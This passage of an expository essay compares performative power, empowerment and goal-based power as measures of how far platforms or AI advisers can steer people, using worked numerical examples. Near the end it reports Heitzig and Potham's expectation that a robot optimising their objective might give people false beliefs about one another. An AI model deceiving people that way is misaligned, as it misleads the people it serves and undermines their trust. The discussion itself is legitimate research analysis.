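Someone interested in steering would do best to measure how much a site could raise the share of people who pick a given item. The first site could raise the share of any of items 2 through 10 by 10 percentage points, and the second could raise it by 100. These figures describe the difference in control much better than 0.9 and 1. But this measure leaves out the loss to the seller of item 1, so it should supplement performative power rather than replace it.

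The investigator could instead limit the action set to actions that don't lose money, as Hardt and colleagues do in their theorem about competing firms. If random picks would ruin the site's sales, only the present pages remain in the set, and both measures fall to zero. The measures then agree only because the investigator has assumed that the site would never carry out the disruption. That assumption fails if the site can credibly threaten to do it.

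### Changes that cancel out

Suppose that half the people on a video site pick video A and half pick B, and that a new layout makes everyone switch to the other video. Performative power is 1, because everyone's choice changes. The per-person capacity is zero, because a randomly drawn person is equally likely to pick A or B under either layout. The totals for each video are also the same under both layouts, so the layout can't be inferred from them.

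A log with names carries 1 bit if the observer knows what each person picks under the present layout. She only has to check whether someone who always picks A has now picked B. The names don't help if every combination of video preferences seems equally likely to her, because any list of names and choices is then as probable under one layout as under the other.

If the observer can guess each person's usual choice correctly 80% of the time, one person's click gives her up to 0.28 bits about the layout. As with contextual empowerment, extra knowledge never lowers the average capacity, which here is 0 bits with no knowledge of people's usual choices, 0.28 with this partial knowledge and 1 with full knowledge. When everyone gets the same layout, the observer can also combine her guesses. With 21 people, she could identify the layout by majority vote and be wrong less than 1% of the time.

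The totals would also be half and half if everyone ignored the layout and tossed a coin. Performative power would then be zero, if the recorded data are each person's probabilities. An investigator can tell the two situations apart by grouping people by their past choices. If the layout makes everyone switch, the share picking A falls from 100% to zero among those who used to pick it. If everyone tosses a coin, about half of that group picks A, the same share as among everyone else.

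Fixing this therefore requires a more detailed sensor, whereas the trivial page designs required a coarser one. An investigator can do both by rounding off what people do while keeping a record of who did it. Cancellation then no longer makes the measures disagree, since the capacity is 1 bit and the performative power is 1, the maximum for each with two layouts. A platform with user accounts can usually keep this record, but an outsider who sees only traffic totals can't.

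### Different starting points

Suppose a feed has three settings, which make the share of news in everyone's viewing 0, 0.5 or 1. Its capacity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, whichever setting is in use. Its performative power is 1 if the current share is 0 or 1, and 0.5 if the current share is 0.5.

A platform expecting an investigation could therefore halve its performative power score by switching to the middle setting, without giving up any of its options. It couldn't reduce the score further, because the two ends are a distance of 1 apart and no two outcomes can be further apart than twice the score, as in Hardt and colleagues' bound on steering.

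Replacing the distance from the status quo with the largest distance between any two actions solves this problem, since the largest distance is 1 in all three cases. Which distance is better depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much her viewing could change tomorrow needs the distance from the status quo. A regulator comparing two platforms may prefer the largest distance, because it doesn't depend on what each platform is doing at the time of measurement.

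The measure still differs from capacity after the replacement. If the sensor could distinguish settings of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001, they would also have a capacity of 1.58 bits, but the largest distance would be a thousand times smaller.

Resetting the starting point each month can cause a more serious error. Suppose an investigator considers only changes of up to 0.1, because larger ones seem unrealistic. A platform with finer settings could raise the share from zero by 0.1 a month. The investigator would find a performative power of 0.1 every month, yet after ten months the share would have risen from 0 to 1.

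Oberman prevents this by measuring an adviser's influence against what a person would do without the adviser, however long the two have been in contact. The baseline then doesn't shift whenever the adviser changes the person's behaviour. Oberman concedes that it can go out of date, because people may lose skills they no longer practise. A driver who has followed a navigation app for years might no longer be able to find a route she used to drive without the app.

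### Options that serve nobody's goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed an example in which more empowerment leaves a person worse off. She stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and a board of seven switches. She has three steps and wants to get into one of the rooms. A robot controls whether the doors or the switches respond to her, but it doesn't know which room she wants.

If the switches work and the doors don't, at each step she can flip one of the seven switches or wait, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories over three steps, or 9 bits. If the doors work and the switches don't, she can enter any of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never leave the hub, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose working switches over working doors, and she could not enter any room. The difference in bits grows without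 limit as switches or steps are added.

These figures come from the feedback version of empowerment, which counts whole histories. The 2005 version, which counts only final states, gives the same ranking. In three steps she can leave any combination of up to three switches flipped, which gives 64 final states, or 6 bits. With working doors, she can end up in any of the four rooms or the hub, which gives five final states, or 2.32 bits.

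Performative power also does not account for the person's goals. Suppose we treat the person as the one who acts, and measure how far she can move things from where they would be if she did nothing. If a flipped switch and a change of room each count as a distance of 1, her score is 3 with the switches and 1 with the doors. The measure does not account for a firm's goals either. A platform that could move 30% of its viewers to certain videos has the same performative power whether or not those videos earn it money.

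A sensor that registers only which room she is in would fix the ranking. Her empowerment would then be zero with the switches and 3.70 bits with the doors. Salge and colleagues suggest something similar for robots, which is to calculate an agent's empowerment using only a location sensor if it should concentrate on changing its location. But whoever picks the sensor must already know that rooms matter and switches don't, so the choice of sensor brings in the goals that the formula leaves out.

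Heitzig, one of the co-authors of the switchboard example, had proposed a measure that includes goals explicitly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start with a person's capability C_g(s) to attain each goal g from state s. It is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise,

C_g(s) = γ E[C_g(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and γ is a number slightly below 1. The capability is thus the probability that she attains the goal, with a small reduction for each step of delay. Calculating it requires a model of how she would behave if she wanted that goal. Her power is

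I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours goals she can attain reliably, and Heitzig and Potham regard 2 as a natural choice. If she can attain any of k goals with certainty and without delay, her power is log₂ k.

Their rules require every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, so we can add "stay in the hub" as a fifth goal alongside the four rooms. If we ignore delay, her power is then log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, with the doors and zero with the switches, which is the sensible ranking.

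This result depends mostly on the list of goals, though. Suppose we also count each of the 128 patterns of switches as a possible goal, since somebody might want one of them. With the switches, she can now attain 64 patterns and the goal of staying in the hub, which gives 6.02 bits. With the doors, she can attain the four rooms, the hub and the present pattern, which gives only 2.58 bits, so the switches again score higher. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system might end up with a "convenient" but inaccurate set of goals.

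A clearer advantage of their measure is that it allows for human error. Suppose each button on a machine delivers a different item, and a person is 21 times as likely to press the button she wants as any particular wrong one. The table uses ζ = 2 and ignores delay.

| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Goal-based power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 1.82 | 2.32 |
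| 20 | 52.5% | 2.46 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 17.5% | 1.61 | 6.64 |

The person's goal-based power, meaning her power to get what she wants, peaks at 20 buttons, in line with a formula that Heitzig and Potham derive for the best menu size. Her empowerment always rises with the number of buttons. A platform that expanded the menu from 20 buttons to 100 would raise her empowerment by 2.32 bits but lower her goal-based power by 0.85 bits.

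The goal-based measure can also assign power to people who are merely lucky. If someone is warm, fed and dry whatever she does, and these are three of her possible goals, they contribute 1.58 bits to her power even if she can change nothing. In this case the measure fails to meet Oberman's requirement that a measure of power reflect steering and not luck.

The evidence that a robot could safely use it as an objective is still theoretical. Heitzig and Potham conclude from small models that such a robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order. They also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make those people's goals harder to attain.

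Oberman measures the adviser's power and the person's power separately instead of using a single measure for both. The adviser's power is how far it can move a person's course from the default. The person's power is what she can still guarantee for each possible goal, whatever the adviser says. For example, suppose she would always make the right choice on her own but follows the adviser's suggestion in 30% of her decisions. The adviser can change up to 30% of her choices, and she can guarantee the right choice only 70% of the time. These figures add up to 100% because the example has only one right choice and a single kind of influence. In general, an adviser's ability to divert a person need not determine her ability to get what she wants.

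### How many outcomes and how far

A coarse enough sensor can remove trivial differences, but the two measures can still rank platforms differently, even when the sensor has only two readings and each platform has only two actions. A platform that can cut a link's click rate from 27% to zero has a capacity of 0.157 bits. One that can cut it from 70% to 30% changes more clicks, 40 in a hundred instead of 27, but has a capacity of only 0.119 bits. Clicks are common on the second platform with either action, so a click there is weaker evidence of which action the platform took.

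If people respond to each action in a completely predictable way, we can count how many outcomes a platform can produce that are all at least a given distance apart. The table gives this count for the 1,024 page designs, a platform that can set the share of reading time to 0 or 1, and a platform with eleven settings from 0 to 1.

| Smallest difference that counts | 1,024 designs | Two settings | Eleven settings |
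|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 1,024 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With a perfect sensor, the capacity is the logarithm of the first row, which gives 10 bits, 1 bit and 3.46 bits. The largest difference at which a platform still has two outcomes is its longest possible move, which is 0.001 for the page designs and 1 for the other two platforms. If a platform's present setting is at one end of its range, the length of that move is also its performative power.

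Choosing a sensor means choosing a row of the table. In the row for 0.1, the page designs count as a single outcome and the platform with eleven settings ranks first, which is reasonable for many purposes. But in that row, a platform with settings of 0 and 0.1 would have the same empowerment as one with settings of 0 and 1, even though it can move people only a tenth as far. Performative power distinguishes those two platforms, but it gives the platforms with two and eleven settings the same score if both start at one end. A better sensor or distance can make either measure more useful, but empowerment would still depend on how many outcomes a platform can produce, and performative power on how far it can move people.
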